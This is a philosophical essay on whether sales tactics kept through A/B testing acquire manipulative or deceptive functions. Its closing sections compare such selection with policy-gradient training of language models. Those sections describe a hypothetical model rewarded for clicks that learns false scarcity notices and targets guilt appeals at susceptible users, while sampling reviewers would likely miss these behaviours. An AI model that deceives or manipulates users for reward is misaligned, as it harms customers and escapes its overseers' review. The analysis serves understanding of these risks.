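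Garson's main example is competition between synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Experiments in the 1960s showed that if a kitten cannot see with one eye in its first months, most cells in its visual cortex end up responding only to the other eye. If it can see with neither eye, the cells continue to respond to both. Lack of use therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and researchers concluded that connections from the working eye drive out the others. Synapses do not reproduce, but Garson thinks the surviving ones have acquired a new function, which is to do whatever made them survive.

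Garson gives three reasons for defining functions by past selection. Such a definition distinguishes functions from lucky accidents, helps explain why a thing is there, and allows a thing to fail at its function. He argues that retention meets all three requirements, so anyone who accepts Millikan's theory for these reasons should drop its condition that the thing must be a copy. The argument seems to fit the painted sign, which is in the window because it brought in customers, and which could stop bringing them in. But Garson presents his theory as one of biological function and says that failing to cover artifacts would not count against it. In a later paper, he suggests that some social institutions may qualify, but applying the theory to shop signs goes further than he does.

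Garson's critics reply that the theory gives functions to too many things. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but withstanding erosion is not the function of their hardness. Garson answers that selection takes place within a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Rocks on a beach don't affect one another in this way, but the five signs do, because only one can stay in the window. Critics then pointed to rocks that grind one another down in a rock tumbler. Garson accepts that one of the critics' objections requires a substantial change to his theory. He adds that the traditional theory has a similar problem. Under some conditions, clay crystals may reproduce and undergo a kind of natural selection, but a crystal that fails to split is not malfunctioning.

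The population condition leads to an odd result for sales messages. Suppose the shopkeeper had room for all five signs and kept every one that attracted at least ten customers a day. No sign would affect another's chances, so on Garson's account none would gain a function from being kept. But a sign that attracted twelve customers a day would have stayed for much the same reason as the winner of the contest, and it is hard to see why only the winner should have the function of attracting customers.

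The online "Only 2 left" message is less clear-cut than the painted sign. The shop's server makes each visitor's copy from the stored text, not from an earlier display. A clause in Millikan's book might still connect the displays. It counts a maker's earlier products as ancestors of its later ones if the maker's function is to produce things that are alike in the relevant way. If the server is such a maker, the displays from the test are ancestors of today's displays, which could then have a direct function. The stored text, which the team kept when it deleted the other four, would still have survived without being copied.

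A defender of Millikan could also argue that the winning message gets a derived function from the test itself. Companies run A/B tests to find messages that sell, so a message that stays on the page as a result has the function of selling. This argument does not make hurrying customers one of its functions, but Garson's theory could, if hurrying customers is why the message outsold its rivals. Without his theory, it is hard to argue that a message nobody copied has any function beyond what people wanted from it.

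### Whether selection is the right idea for artifacts

The philosopher Beth Preston agrees that artifacts have proper functions but thinks that theories built for biology explain them badly. In *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective*, she argues that selection does not pick out functions correctly even in biology and that fitness has no counterpart in culture. She recommends instead studying how people reproduce and use things.

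Fitness is hard to measure for a sales line. A biologist can count a deer's fawns, but a sales line could count as successful because a thousand people use it occasionally, because ten people use it constantly, or because it has made one firm rich. Millikan's rough conditions, however, do not mention fitness. They require only that people copied the line because of something it had done, and checking this comes close to the study of reproduction that Preston recommends.

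Cummins has a different objection to basing functions on selection, which MacIntyre also discusses. When birds with better wings leave more offspring than those with worse ones, both kinds of wing enable flight, so this shared function cannot explain why one kind spreads. Similarly, all five of the shop's messages were there to sell, and presumably each sold something. Millikan replies that a trait's function is what it was selected for, meaning the effect that gave its past bearers an advantage. This reply is more convincing when the effect is specific. The message about free returns may have reassured people, while "Only 2 left" probably hurried them, and that difference could explain why one message won. A further problem is deciding which of a winner's effects counts as its function.

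People also put artifacts to new uses quickly. MacIntyre reports Preston's example of plastic bottles that people turn into bird feeders, which she thinks suits Cummins's kind of function better than Millikan's. A seller might likewise put a countdown timer made for auctions beside a product that has no deadline. On Cummins's account, the timer can have the function of hurrying buyers as soon as it hurries them. Millikan would first attribute the new purpose to the seller's use of the timer. The timer would later acquire a direct function of hurrying buyers if people copied such timers because they hurried buyers.

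### Choosing deliberately

Deliberately keeping the best-selling message can still count as selection, though one might call it design. Breeders also choose deliberately, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* compares nature's selection to their choices. George Price, whose equation separates selection from transformation, wanted a definition broad enough to cover every kind of selection. In a paper published after his death, Price (1995) argued that the definition should be physical and leave out preferences and decision making. On a definition like that, it makes no difference whether an editor or a hawk does the choosing.

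A broad definition settles only how to use the word. Whether selection explains a particular tactic depends on how much of the explanation lies in people's reasons for choosing it. Desmond argues in *The Generalized Selective Environment* that explanations by selection all "screen off" agency, meaning that they explain why a thing fits its surroundings well without relying on anyone's plans. One of his examples is the honor norms of herding communities, where people approve of violence in response to insults. Livestock is easy to steal, and herders often live too far apart to rely on a court or a council. A reputation for hitting back may therefore protect a herder's animals, whether or not anyone adopted the norm for that reason.

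The shop's test fits this pattern. Anyone who followed the rule of keeping the message that sold the most would have kept "Only 2 left", whatever they knew about psychology. If a copywriter had thrown out four drafts before the test because he expected the fifth to mislead the most people, the message would be a product of design, because his expectation would explain the choice. Many real tactics, such as Upworthy's headlines, probably involve both design and selection by testing.

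Desmond also warns that it is hard to separate a cultural item from the environment that selects it, because people's minds belong to both. Readers who tire of clickbait become a different audience for the next headline. This change makes it harder to say under what conditions a headline formula succeeded.

### Functions from plans

Another family of theories bases an artifact's function on what people plan to do with it. MacIntyre traces this approach to the philosopher Randall Dipert and treats the work of Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas as its mature form. Houkes and Vermaas hold that artifacts get their functions from use plans, or plans for using a thing to achieve a goal. Designers communicate these plans to users, and both groups can judge whether a plan is reasonable.

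Such theories easily explain how new things can have functions. This morning's headline has a function as soon as the editor plans to attract readers with it, and the painted sign gets its function in the same way. But these theories leave little room for a function that nobody has thought of. By Dipert's definition, someone who uses a thing as an instrument must believe that its properties are a means to her goal. The shop's team believes that "Only 2 left" is a means to more sales but has no belief about hurrying people. If functions come only from such plans, the message's function is to sell, and its influence on customers' judgment is a side effect, even if that influence is why the message won.

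A vendor can supply the missing plan. If a vendor tells shops that a countdown timer makes customers hurry, a shopkeeper who installs it for that reason has adopted the vendor's plan, even if the customers do not know about the plan. However, a shopkeeper who copies the timer from a rival's page without finding out what it does has no such plan, and on this approach his timer might not have the same function as the vendor's.

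MacIntyre's example of a footpath shows that something no one planned can persist because of its effects, which theories based on plans may miss. People walking to a stream trample the grass and make a path. Others follow it because it is easier than pushing through the brush, and their feet keep it open, though each walker intends only to reach the stream. A confusing sign-up page could persist in a similar way if customers' mistakes brought in revenue and the staff kept the page for the revenue.

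On Millikan's account, a tool can get functions from both its designer's plans and its history. In her 1984 book she wrote that every tool has the derived function its designer intended. A hammer also has a direct function if people kept making hammers because they worked. A particular user's purpose belongs to what the user is doing, not to the hammer. She added that the intended and selected functions of tools usually coincide. They may differ for a tactic that spread without anyone understanding it.

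### When the two functions conflict

The small "Sponsored" label on a search engine's advertisements shows how an intended and a selected function could conflict. The designer may have shrunk the label to tidy the page while still wanting people to notice it. If the company kept the new size, and other search engines copied it, because people overlooked the label and clicked on more advertisements, then the small size would have acquired the function of letting advertisements pass for ordinary results. The label would still have the function of identifying advertisements, but its small size would keep it from doing so.

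Fagerberg counts such conflicts against Garson's theory, but Garson considers them an interesting result. His example is the brain's reward system. Evolution gave it the function of pursuing goals such as food and sex, but a person's experience with cocaine can give it the function of pursuing the drug instead of those goals. Garson points out that the traditional theory allows conflicts too. Millikan, for example, discusses a speaker who says "pass the salt" sarcastically. The phrase keeps its direct function of getting someone to pass the salt, while the speaker's intention gives it a contrary one.

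It is less certain that a selected function is a purpose in the same sense as an intended one. Millikan claimed in 2004 that no interesting theoretical line separates biological purposes from intentional ones. *PURPOSES, PARTS, AND PERSONS* (2020) disagrees. It accepts that intentions and the brain mechanisms behind them plausibly have proper functions, but denies that intentions are purposeful only because they have such functions. If this is right, the small label's function could be to be overlooked without anyone having that purpose, and the company would not acquire the purpose just by keeping the label.

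### When rewriting explains the spread

A tactic that spread through cultural attraction alone has no selected function. When editors turn plain headlines into curiosity headlines because they like how those sound, they give each one a derived function. But the effects of earlier curiosity headlines on readers did not make the style common.

When selection and attraction both operate, selection accounts for only part of the result. The worked example in the discussion of attraction ended with 289 curiosity headlines. There would have been 270 even if writers had copied both styles equally often, so the extra copying added only 19.

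It would be pointless to ask which 19 headlines have the function. Garson holds that selection partly explains how common a trait is in a population, but he doubts that it explains why a particular animal has the trait. So one could say that the curiosity style has a selected function even though selection explains little of its spread in this example. The claim would be stronger if later rounds of copying depended more on clicks, and it would fail if writers had copied the style more often for reasons unrelated to its effect on readers.

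A stable share does not show whether a style has a selected function. Among ruffs, a species of bird, about 1 percent of males look like females, and Garson says that these males' unusual features have functions even though selection keeps them rare. In the hypothetical market where curiosity headlines level off at 60 percent, both styles get the same click-through rate, but the curiosity gap keeps its function. If their share fell, curiosity headlines would get more clicks than plain ones, and writers would return to them. When rewriting alone holds the share steady, the style has no selected function, because clicks do not help keep the share there.

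## Whether a function can make a tactic manipulative

A tactic has a manipulative function only if people kept or copied it because it got round someone's judgment. It isn't enough that the tactic happened to have this effect. A tactic also isn't manipulative just because its function is to get clicks or sales. Selling isn't manipulative in itself, and a plain headline telling parents that a school is closing can have the function of getting clicks.

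### Selection of and selection for

Elliott Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, discusses a sorting toy that illustrates the difference between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* it. Someone pours a mixture of round and square marbles through a filter with round holes. All the round marbles are red and none of the square ones are, so only red marbles come out. The filter has selected red marbles, but it selected them for being round. A round green marble would also have passed. In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* a trait when things that have it do better on average than things that lack it, and selection *for* a trait when having it causes them to do better.

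Suppose "Only 2 left" was the only one of the shop's five messages in red type. The test would have selected a red message, but perhaps not because it was red. The team could find out by testing "Only 2 left" in black and the promise of free returns in red.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that the theory of natural selection could use this distinction. Someone who picks out marbles can have roundness in mind, but nature has no mind, and Fodor thought there were no general laws about which traits help animals survive. Sober replies that "selection for" is a claim about causes. Fodor accepts that the filter sorts by shape because of how it is built, and Sober asks why mechanisms in nature could not work similarly.

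People at the shop did choose the winner, but they considered only sales. To learn what the test selected for, they would have to learn why customers bought. If the message raised sales by convincing customers that the item would soon be gone, the test selected for causing that belief as well as for raising sales.

### Would the tactic still have won?

One way to find out whether a tactic won by getting round people's judgment is to ask whether it would still have won if they had understood how it worked or known the relevant facts. Some accounts of manipulation contain a similar idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Strudler thinks an influence is manipulative if it has the desired effect only because the person is unaware of the chain of events behind it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't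 aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.

A tactic can pass the understanding test even if people don't notice it. Visitors to the education site that Ascend redesigned may not have noticed that a bright background drew their eyes to the search box, but they would presumably have used the box just as readily if someone had told them.

A shop could run the test as an experiment. In an invented example, it divides 400,000 visitors into four equal groups. Two groups see the promise of free returns, and two see the false notice. One group in each pair also sees the true stock, which is 340 items.

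| Message | Purchases when the page hides the stock | Purchases when the page shows the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Free returns | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| "Only 2 left" | 5,500 | 4,950 |

The false notice leads by 500 purchases among visitors who don't know the stock, but has no lead among those who do. If the shop really had two items, the extra line would confirm the notice, and the notice would probably keep its lead.

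True statements can also fail the test. If 300 more will arrive tomorrow, "Only 2 left" is accurate, but most customers who knew about the delivery would have no reason to hurry. The encyclopedia describes evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 percent survive than when told that 10 percent die. A patient who saw that the two statements were equivalent would have no reason to treat them differently.

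Curiosity headlines are harder to judge because readers can see that something is missing. Readers who knew the whole story would have little reason to click, but that doesn't make the headline manipulative, since people who know how a detective novel ends may not read it either. The relevant fact is whether the answer is worth the reader's time. "A Librarian Found a Locked Box in the Basement. Then She Opened It" passes if readers would still have clicked knowing how interesting the contents were, but not what they were. It fails if the box held old receipts and readers clicked only because they expected more. The verdict can therefore differ between articles. If curiosity headlines outperformed plain ones mainly because readers overestimated the stories, editors would have been selecting headlines for raising false expectations.

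Some manipulation passes the test. The encyclopedia points out that people can hardly fail to notice nagging, peer pressure or a guilt trip. Amazon customers who clicked through page after page to cancel Prime could likewise tell that the process was slow, but they still had to go through it. Radim Belohrad suggests that the manipulator's intention may be hidden even when the influence is not. This doesn't help with tactics that no one planned, because there is no manipulative intention to hide.

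### Accounts that look for a state of mind

Someone could agree that the shop's notice bypassed customers' judgment and still deny that it was manipulation, because nobody intended it to do that. A story in *Manipulative Actions*, a 1996 article by the philosopher Robert Noggle, helps explain why this view is appealing. B. F. Skinner's students supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped toward the door, and soon he was lecturing from the hallway. Suppose instead that the students had made no agreement, and looked up whenever he neared the door because they hoped the lecture was ending. Skinner might still have drifted into the hallway, but it would be odd to say that anyone had manipulated him.

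Noggle defines manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that the influencer thinks should govern them. A seller who miscounts his stock and sincerely announces that two items are left is therefore not manipulating anyone. The shop's team isn't either, since it aimed only to sell.

Klenk objects in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that many manipulators have no such aim. A school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where students are most likely to take it wants them to eat better. At most he accepts as a side effect that they will choose without thinking, yet Klenk considers him manipulative. Sellers could make a similar excuse, because they want the sale and don't care how customers reason. Noggle's defenders could answer that a seller who knowingly relies on a false belief does aim at that belief, as a means to the sale. This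 answer doesn't cover the shop's team, which had no idea why its message won.

A definition could instead require only an aim to influence people. The shop's team had that aim, but so does everyone who writes an advertisement, so the definition would need something else to separate manipulation from honest persuasion.

Marcia Baron proposes recklessness as an intermediate state of mind in *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2014). Mens rea is the legal term for the guilty state of mind that a crime requires, and for some crimes recklessness is enough. Baron holds that a manipulator must aim to get someone to do something, but can be reckless about how he does it, without intending to manipulate. This fits the shop, whose team wanted sales and announced a stock level that nobody had checked, which carried an obvious risk of misleading people. But recklessness usually means disregarding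 a known risk, so a designer who shrinks a "Sponsored" label to tidy the page, and never imagines that it will confuse anyone, would not usually count as reckless.

The philosopher Kate Manne's chapter *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive* (2014) describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her too little attention. The presents make them feel guilty, which seems to be part of why she gives them, though she would sincerely deny it. If sincere denials settled the matter, people could avoid manipulating others simply by deceiving themselves. A sales team could do something similar if it half suspected why a message sold so well and preferred not to ask, and outsiders would struggle to tell it from a team that never thought of the question. The woman's case shows that manipulation needn't be conscious, but because she does have a motive, it leaves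 open whether people can manipulate without any such motive.

On Klenk's account, people manipulate when they choose a way of influencing someone without choosing it for its potential to reveal reasons to that person. They are negligent, but they need not have a bad aim or intend any harm. This condition covers both the cafeteria manager and a husband who tells his wife he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat his cooking. It also fits A/B testing closely, because a team that keeps whatever sells best hasn't asked whether the winning version gives customers a good reason to buy.

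But the team would have been just as careless if the promise of free returns had won. Klenk's condition seems to make that message manipulative too, although it tells customers something useful. He may accept this, since he also thinks a politician is manipulative if they win votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but don't care about the environment. People who think a good argument can't manipulate anyone will take this as a reason to reject his account. A shop could come closer to avoiding manipulation, as Klenk defines it, by testing only messages that give customers a real reason to buy and letting sales decide among those.

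### Deception by function

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus and eat the males that respond. Biologists call this deception, though the firefly presumably doesn't intend to deceive. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, define something as deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation and does cause it. The function can come from a person's intention, as in a lie, or from past selection, as in the flashes.

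Function also distinguishes deception from error. A capuchin monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks a predator is near misleads the others without deceiving them. Monkeys have alarm calls because the calls were accurate often enough, so the calls' function is not to mislead. Artiga and Paternotte leave harm and benefit out of their definition of deception because people tell white lies that help the listener and sometimes harm the speaker. A false stock notice can therefore deceive a customer even if she would have bought the item anyway and loses nothing by believing it.

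The account suggests that the shop's "Only 2 left" message started as something like an error. It misled visitors during the two-week test, but nobody had yet kept it because of that effect. Misleading people could become its function once the team kept it for the sales that the false belief produced. Artiga and Paternotte say that functions take time to develop, though they allow for fairly recent ones and for tactics that lose their power when they become too common. They set no minimum, so it is unclear whether a single two-week test would be enough.

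One could object that the test may have selected for the belief in scarcity, and that the belief's falsity was incidental, like the color of Sober's marbles. Customers hurry because they believe the item is scarce, whether or not it is. This objection is persuasive if shops copied the notice from other shops where it was usually accurate. The notice's function would then be to tell customers about low stock, and a false copy would resemble the monkey's mistaken alarm. But the hypothetical shop had several hundred items in stock. An accurate notice would have hurried nobody, so a stock notice could win there only by misleading people. Likewise, an accurate signal would not bring the firefly a meal.

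In a later article, *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) answer critics who objected that "misinformation" was either too narrow or too broad. They now say that a deceptive thing has the function of causing a false representation by partly copying something else, as a stick insect copies a branch. On this account, merely hiding a truth is not deception. An advertisement with a barely visible label partly copies an ordinary search result, so it could be deceptive if the company kept the label small because people mistook the advertisement for a result. A curiosity headline hides the answer but doesn't necessarily make anyone believe something false, so it is deceptive only if it has the function of creating false expectations.

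A theory of deception doesn't necessarily explain manipulation. Cohen argues in *Manipulation and Deception* (2018) that manipulation can cause false beliefs without being deception, and a guilt trip may cause no false beliefs. According to the preface to *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), its author first planned to treat deception as a kind of manipulation, but changed his mind partly because of Artiga and Paternotte's arguments.

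One could still borrow their idea and call a tactic manipulative if its function is to bypass or distort people's judgment. This gives a sensible answer about Skinner. When the students merely hoped to leave, their glances drew him into the hallway, but that effect wasn't why they kept glancing. The glances therefore had no such function, so the definition can explain, without mentioning intention, why nobody manipulated him. It works less well for pressure that leaves the victim thinking clearly, such as a threat to sulk. No rival definition has won general agreement either. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, says philosophers still lack a broad theory of manipulation, and *Online manipulation* reports that some scholars think it too varied to have any core cases.

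### Who is responsible

The Stanford Encyclopedia separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when manipulation is wrong. Whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question that depends on what people knew, could have found out and could have changed. A designer who innocently shrank a label may have made a page manipulative without deserving blame. If a seller tries to lie about his stock but has miscounted, he deserves blame even though his notice happens to be true.

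If "manipulative" describes a function, the notice can be manipulative, much as a map can be misleading. But a line of text can't be held responsible, so the manipulator, if there is one, must be a person or an organization.

The person who chose two weeks of sales as the metric made it possible for a false message to win, and he could have foreseen that falsehoods sometimes sell. But counting sales is ordinary business, and the metric would have done no harm if every message in the test had been honest. He bears more responsibility if he also decided that nobody needed to check the messages before they went live.

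When nobody intended the effect, the firm is the best candidate for the manipulator. It shows the message to customers, profits from it, receives their complaints and can take it down. It may owe customers a correction or a refund even if none of its employees deserves blame, just as a bank that overcharges someone by mistake must return the money. The people in the firm can still be responsible to different degrees. A copywriter who made up a stock level did something worse than an engineer who assigned visitors to groups at random. A shopkeeper who installed a vendor's countdown timer without knowing that it restarted is responsible mainly for not checking it.

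A firm might argue that every page influences customers somehow, so it does nothing wrong by keeping the version that works best. The encyclopedia discusses a similar defense of nudges and answers it with the example of Jones, who is riding a packed subway car to a job interview. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle Jones to push a rival candidate out the door just before it closes.

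### When keeping a tactic becomes intending its effect

Suppose an analyst at the shop runs the experiment that displays the true stock and shows the manager the results. If the manager then keeps the notice to get the sales that come from customers' false belief, he intends to mislead them, even though he never planned the tactic. This is true even if he would be equally happy for them to buy for a better reason, just as a burglar who would have been happy to find the door unlocked still breaks the window intentionally.

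Keeping the notice for a while doesn't always show such an intention. If engineers need two days to remove it, the manager foresees that it will mislead more customers but isn't keeping it for that purpose. He is keeping it for that purpose if he leaves it up until the end of the quarter to meet a sales target.

A manager may also suspect that the notice works by misleading people, and cancel the experiment because he expects it to confirm this. He doesn't know that the notice misleads people, but he is disregarding a risk he is aware of, which would count as recklessness.

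In a large company, the analyst who knows a tactic's effect may not be the manager who decides whether it stays on the page. If the analyst tells nobody, the manager has formed no intention to mislead, and combining her knowledge with his decision would attribute to the firm an intention that neither of them had. The firm could still be negligent if it gave her no way to report the problem. Once she has told him, he can no longer say that he looked only at the sales figures.

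## How selecting tactics differs from training a model by gradient descent

Suppose the hypothetical shop stops writing its own messages and uses a language model, a program that generates text word by word, to write one for each visitor. If the model's developers trained it to increase sales, it might write "Only 2 left" even if no one had listed that line as a candidate. Whether this is the same process as the shop's A/B test depends on how the training works.

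### One gradient step

A model turns an input into an output by means of its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Large language models have billions of them. Training by gradient descent needs a measure of error. For each parameter, a computer calculates the slope, which is how fast the error would rise if the parameter increased slightly. It then changes all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the error:

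new value = old value − step size × slope.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and its error is (w − 3)². When w is 5, the error is 4 and the slope is also 4. With a step size of 0.1, w falls to 4.6 and the error to 2.56. The slope there is 3.2, so the next step is smaller. Repeated steps bring w close to 3 without anyone telling the computer that 3 is the best value and without any competition between models.

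### Learning from text and learning from scores

A language model first learns from text written by people. At each point in the text, it gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Softmax, the usual formula, makes each probability proportional to e raised to the power of the score. A gradient step then raises the score of the word that came next and lowers the others. If the text reads "Only 2 left in stock" and the model gave "stock" a probability of 60 percent, the step raises the score of "stock" in proportion to the missing 40 percent.

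The gradient update is the same whether the stock notice was true or false, and whether or not it sold anything. A model may still learn false stock notices, because shops copied the ones that sold well and made them common on the web. In that case, the selection happened among the shops, and the model learned the results, much as Patterson's salesmen learned Crane's talk.

Reinforcement learning uses the results of the model's own outputs. A typical round has four steps:

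1. The model receives a prompt and generates one or more answers, drawing words at random according to its probabilities.
2. A person, another program or a record of what the user did next supplies a score for each answer, called the reward.
3. The training program compares each reward with an average or expected reward.
4. A gradient step makes the answers that did better than expected more likely and the others less likely.

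Researchers call the model's way of choosing outputs its policy, and they call these training methods policy gradient methods. Some of the methods sample several answers to the same prompt and compare each answer's score with the group's average, much like an A/B test with several variants. But the shop's team keeps one message and deletes the rest, while a training step only shifts the probabilities slightly before the model generates more answers.

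### Two rules of growth

Evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through populations, describes selection with the replicator equation. If p is a tactic's share of all the tactics in use, f is its success and F is the average success, then

rate of change of p = p × (f − F).

A tactic's share therefore grows like money at compound interest, with f − F as the interest rate. The equation assumes a large population in which tactics spread in exact proportion to their success and nobody changes them, so it describes real markets only roughly.

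Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compared this equation with the plain policy gradient for a softmax policy. In the simplest case, where each tactic has its own score, one training step changes that score by

step size × p × (f − F).

The product p × (f − F) changes a tactic's share in the replicator equation, but changes its score in the policy gradient. Under the softmax formula, adding the same amount to two scores multiplies both shares by the same factor, so a change in score is comparable to the growth rate of a share, which is f − F in the replicator equation. The policy gradient multiplies f − F by p because a tactic influences training only when the model uses it.

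Suppose 90 percent of the messages from the shop's model offer free returns, 9 percent quote a happy customer and 1 percent include "Only 2 left". The reward is a click, and the average click rate is 1.028 percent. The last two columns are in percentage points, before multiplying by the step size.

| Message | Share | Click rate | Growth rate under selection, f − F | Push on the score under policy gradient, p × (f − F) |
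|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free returns | 90% | 1.0% | −0.028 | −0.0252 |
| Customer quotation | 9% | 1.2% | 0.172 | 0.0155 |
| "Only 2 left" | 1% | 2.0% | 0.972 | 0.0097 |

Under selection, "Only 2 left" grows fastest, at more than five times the rate of the quotation. The policy gradient, however, at first pushes the quotation about 1.6 times as hard as "Only 2 left". In 10,000 messages, the model uses the quotation 900 times and gets 10.8 clicks on average, about 1.5 more than 900 average messages would bring. It uses "Only 2 left" 100 times and gets 2 clicks on average, about 1 more than 100 average messages would bring. The policy gradient depends on these total extra clicks, while the growth rate in the replicator equation depends on the extra clicks per message.

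The difference can last a long time. If both processes move in very small steps, "Only 2 left" overtakes the quotation under the replicator equation when each makes up about 13 percent of the messages and free returns still makes up 74 percent. Under the policy gradient, the quotation first rises to about 64 percent, and "Only 2 left" doesn't catch up until each makes up about 42 percent. Developers who stopped training at the quotation's peak would have a model that mostly used the honest message, even though the false one got more clicks.

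With enough training, the false message would still win. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) proves this for a simplified model that chooses among fixed policies and adjusts only how often it uses each. Under continuous gradient ascent, the share of every policy that earns less than the best one shrinks toward zero.

They also prove that if several policies tie for best, the ones that began with larger shares pull further ahead, whereas the replicator equation would leave the ratio between them unchanged. If the customer quotation also had a click rate of 2 percent, the policy gradient would at first push it nine times as hard as "Only 2 left", because the model already used it nine times as often. Both tactics would beat the free-returns message because they were more successful, but the model's habits from its earlier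 training on text could help determine which of the two took over.

Policy gradient training is also slow to bring back a rare tactic when circumstances change. Hennes and colleagues show this with matching pennies, a game in which a player wins by showing the same side of a coin as an opponent. The opponent shows heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails from then on. By the time of the switch, a player trained by plain policy gradient has nearly stopped choosing tails, so its score for tails rises slowly even though tails now always wins. When the researchers added an option that always lost, the player's shortfall compared with always choosing tails grew in proportion to the length of the game. With Hedge, a learning method equivalent to the replicator equation in discrete steps, the shortfall stayed constant. A model trained on readers who later tire of clickbait might also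 be slow to return to plain headlines.

### Restoring the replicator equation

Using the natural gradient removes the extra p. The length of a natural gradient step depends on how much the output probabilities change, rather than how much the scores change as in an ordinary step. Raising the score of a rare message barely changes the probabilities, so the natural gradient allows a larger increase. In the simple case with one score per tactic, this exactly restores the replicator equation.

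Hennes and colleagues built a training method, Neural Replicator Dynamics, on this result. It applies the natural gradient only to the last stage, where scores become probabilities, and uses ordinary gradients for the rest of the network. This requires changing one line of the program. They tested the method on neural networks learning two small versions of poker and a bidding game called Goofspiel, and reversed the rewards twice during training. In all three games, the new method approached an equilibrium faster than the plain policy gradient and ended closer to it. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only his own.

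The correction is harder to use when training relies on samples. In a batch of 1,000 messages, the shop's model would write "Only 2 left" about ten times, and in 82 percent of such batches none of those messages would get a click. The replicator method gives each result from this message 100 times the weight to make up for its rarity. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) points out that the plain policy gradient cancels this weighting, so its updates vary less, and proposes a method between the two. Favoring rare but successful tactics as strongly as selection would makes training noisier.

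### A shared equation

The similarity extends beyond policy gradients. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from the equation that separates selection from transformation and derives a general form for a step of learning or evolution:

Δθ = M f + b + ξ.

Here θ is the traits of a population or the parameters of a model, and Δθ is the change in them. The term f is the slope of performance, and M determines how far each trait or parameter moves in response to it. The term b covers other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise.

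In natural selection, M describes how traits vary in the population. If all the sales pages in a market are the same length, keeping the pages that sell best cannot make pages longer, even if longer pages would sell more. In ordinary gradient descent, M is the step size, which is the same for every parameter. The computer can calculate from a single model that a change would help, even if no existing variant has that change.

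Some training methods, such as evolution strategies, fall between selecting tactics and gradient descent. Evolution strategies test slightly different parameter settings and move toward the better ones, so they suit problems where nobody can calculate the slope. They resemble Ascend, the program that bred web pages, more than gradient descent does.

Two processes that follow the same equation may not have the same causes. Frank describes his law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It also covers Newton's method for finding the top or bottom of a curve, which involves no competition between rival answers.

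Whether training involves selection depends partly on what we count. If we count whole models, a gradient step only transforms one model, as an editor rewrites a headline, and no model outcompetes another. Reinforcement learning resembles selection if we count the messages a model produces, because they compete for shares of its output. Training on text also changes those shares, but a message's effect on readers plays no part in the change.

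### What weakens the comparison

The formulas for the shop's model assume that each message has its own score, but a real language model uses the same parameters for all its outputs. Showing "Only 2 left" to more visitors doesn't change the shop's promise of free returns. Training a model to write "Only 2 left" more often, however, may also make it more likely to write "Sale ends tonight" or to exaggerate how fast an item will arrive. Such lines can become common before any customer has responded to them. They would then have spread because they resemble a successful line, so their being common would not show that they had succeeded themselves.

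Training also replaces the old model with a changed one at each gradient step, whereas sales tactics spread by copying. When a trainee repeats a colleague's closing line, both people now use it, and other trainees may copy either of them. Companies later copy the finished model onto many computers, but those copies are identical, so copying them doesn't make one tactic more common than another. To select between models, someone has to compare several versions and keep the best.

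William James thought the key to Darwin's mechanism was that variations arise for one reason and survive for another. In gradient descent, the calculation that measures the error also determines how the parameters change, so the changes, unlike mutations, are directed at reducing the error. This difference matters less in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its answers before anyone has scored them. If it never writes a false stock notice, it never gets a reward for one, and only training on something similar can make such a notice more likely. Human sellers also direct their variations. Upworthy's writers, for example, submitted only headlines they expected to do well, so their guesses were probably better than random changes.

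A directed change also needs no foresight. The computer calculates which change in the parameters will raise the reward, and nobody has to know how it will affect a customer's judgment. "Directed" means only that the change follows the slope of the reward, not that someone planned it.

### What makes the model's case stronger

A salesman who gets one result for his whole script may keep a joke that does nothing. A simple policy gradient method also starts with one reward per answer, and uses it to raise or lower the probability of every word in that answer together. But the model keeps varying its answers, which can separate the joke's effect from the rest. Suppose half of its messages contain a joke and half, independently, contain a false stock notice. The notice raises the click rate from 1 to 2 percent, and the joke has no effect. Messages with and without the joke both average 1.5 percent,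 so over many samples the changes to the joke's probability cancel out, while the changes to the notice's probability add up.

Actor-critic methods go further by training a second estimate of how valuable each choice is when the model makes it. With either method, the joke can still become more common along with the notice if the model usually gives them together. But training can pick out the manipulative part of a message without anyone designing another experiment to find it.

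A language model can also use a tactic on some people and not on others. Suppose 10 percent of a shop's visitors accept an offer when the message is plain. A message that makes people feel guilty raises this to 30 percent among a susceptible 5 percent of visitors and lowers it to 8 percent among the rest. If the shop showed everyone the guilt message, 9.1 percent would accept, so the message would lose an A/B test against the plain one. If a model used it only on the susceptible visitors, 11 percent would accept. Persuasion profiling has the same advantage, but the firm has to decide what to record about customers and which appeals to match to them. A model can use clues in what the user has written, without anyone having named the groups or written the appeals.

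Finally, people have fewer chances to read what training selects. Upworthy's editors approved each package, and even Ascend's designers wrote every permitted value. In reinforcement learning, the computer may score and reinforce millions of answers that nobody reads. Someone who does read an answer still can't find the habit behind it by reading the model's parameters. Developers usually inspect samples before releasing a model, but if a false notice appears in one message in a thousand, a reviewer who reads 200 messages has about an 82 percent chance of missing it.

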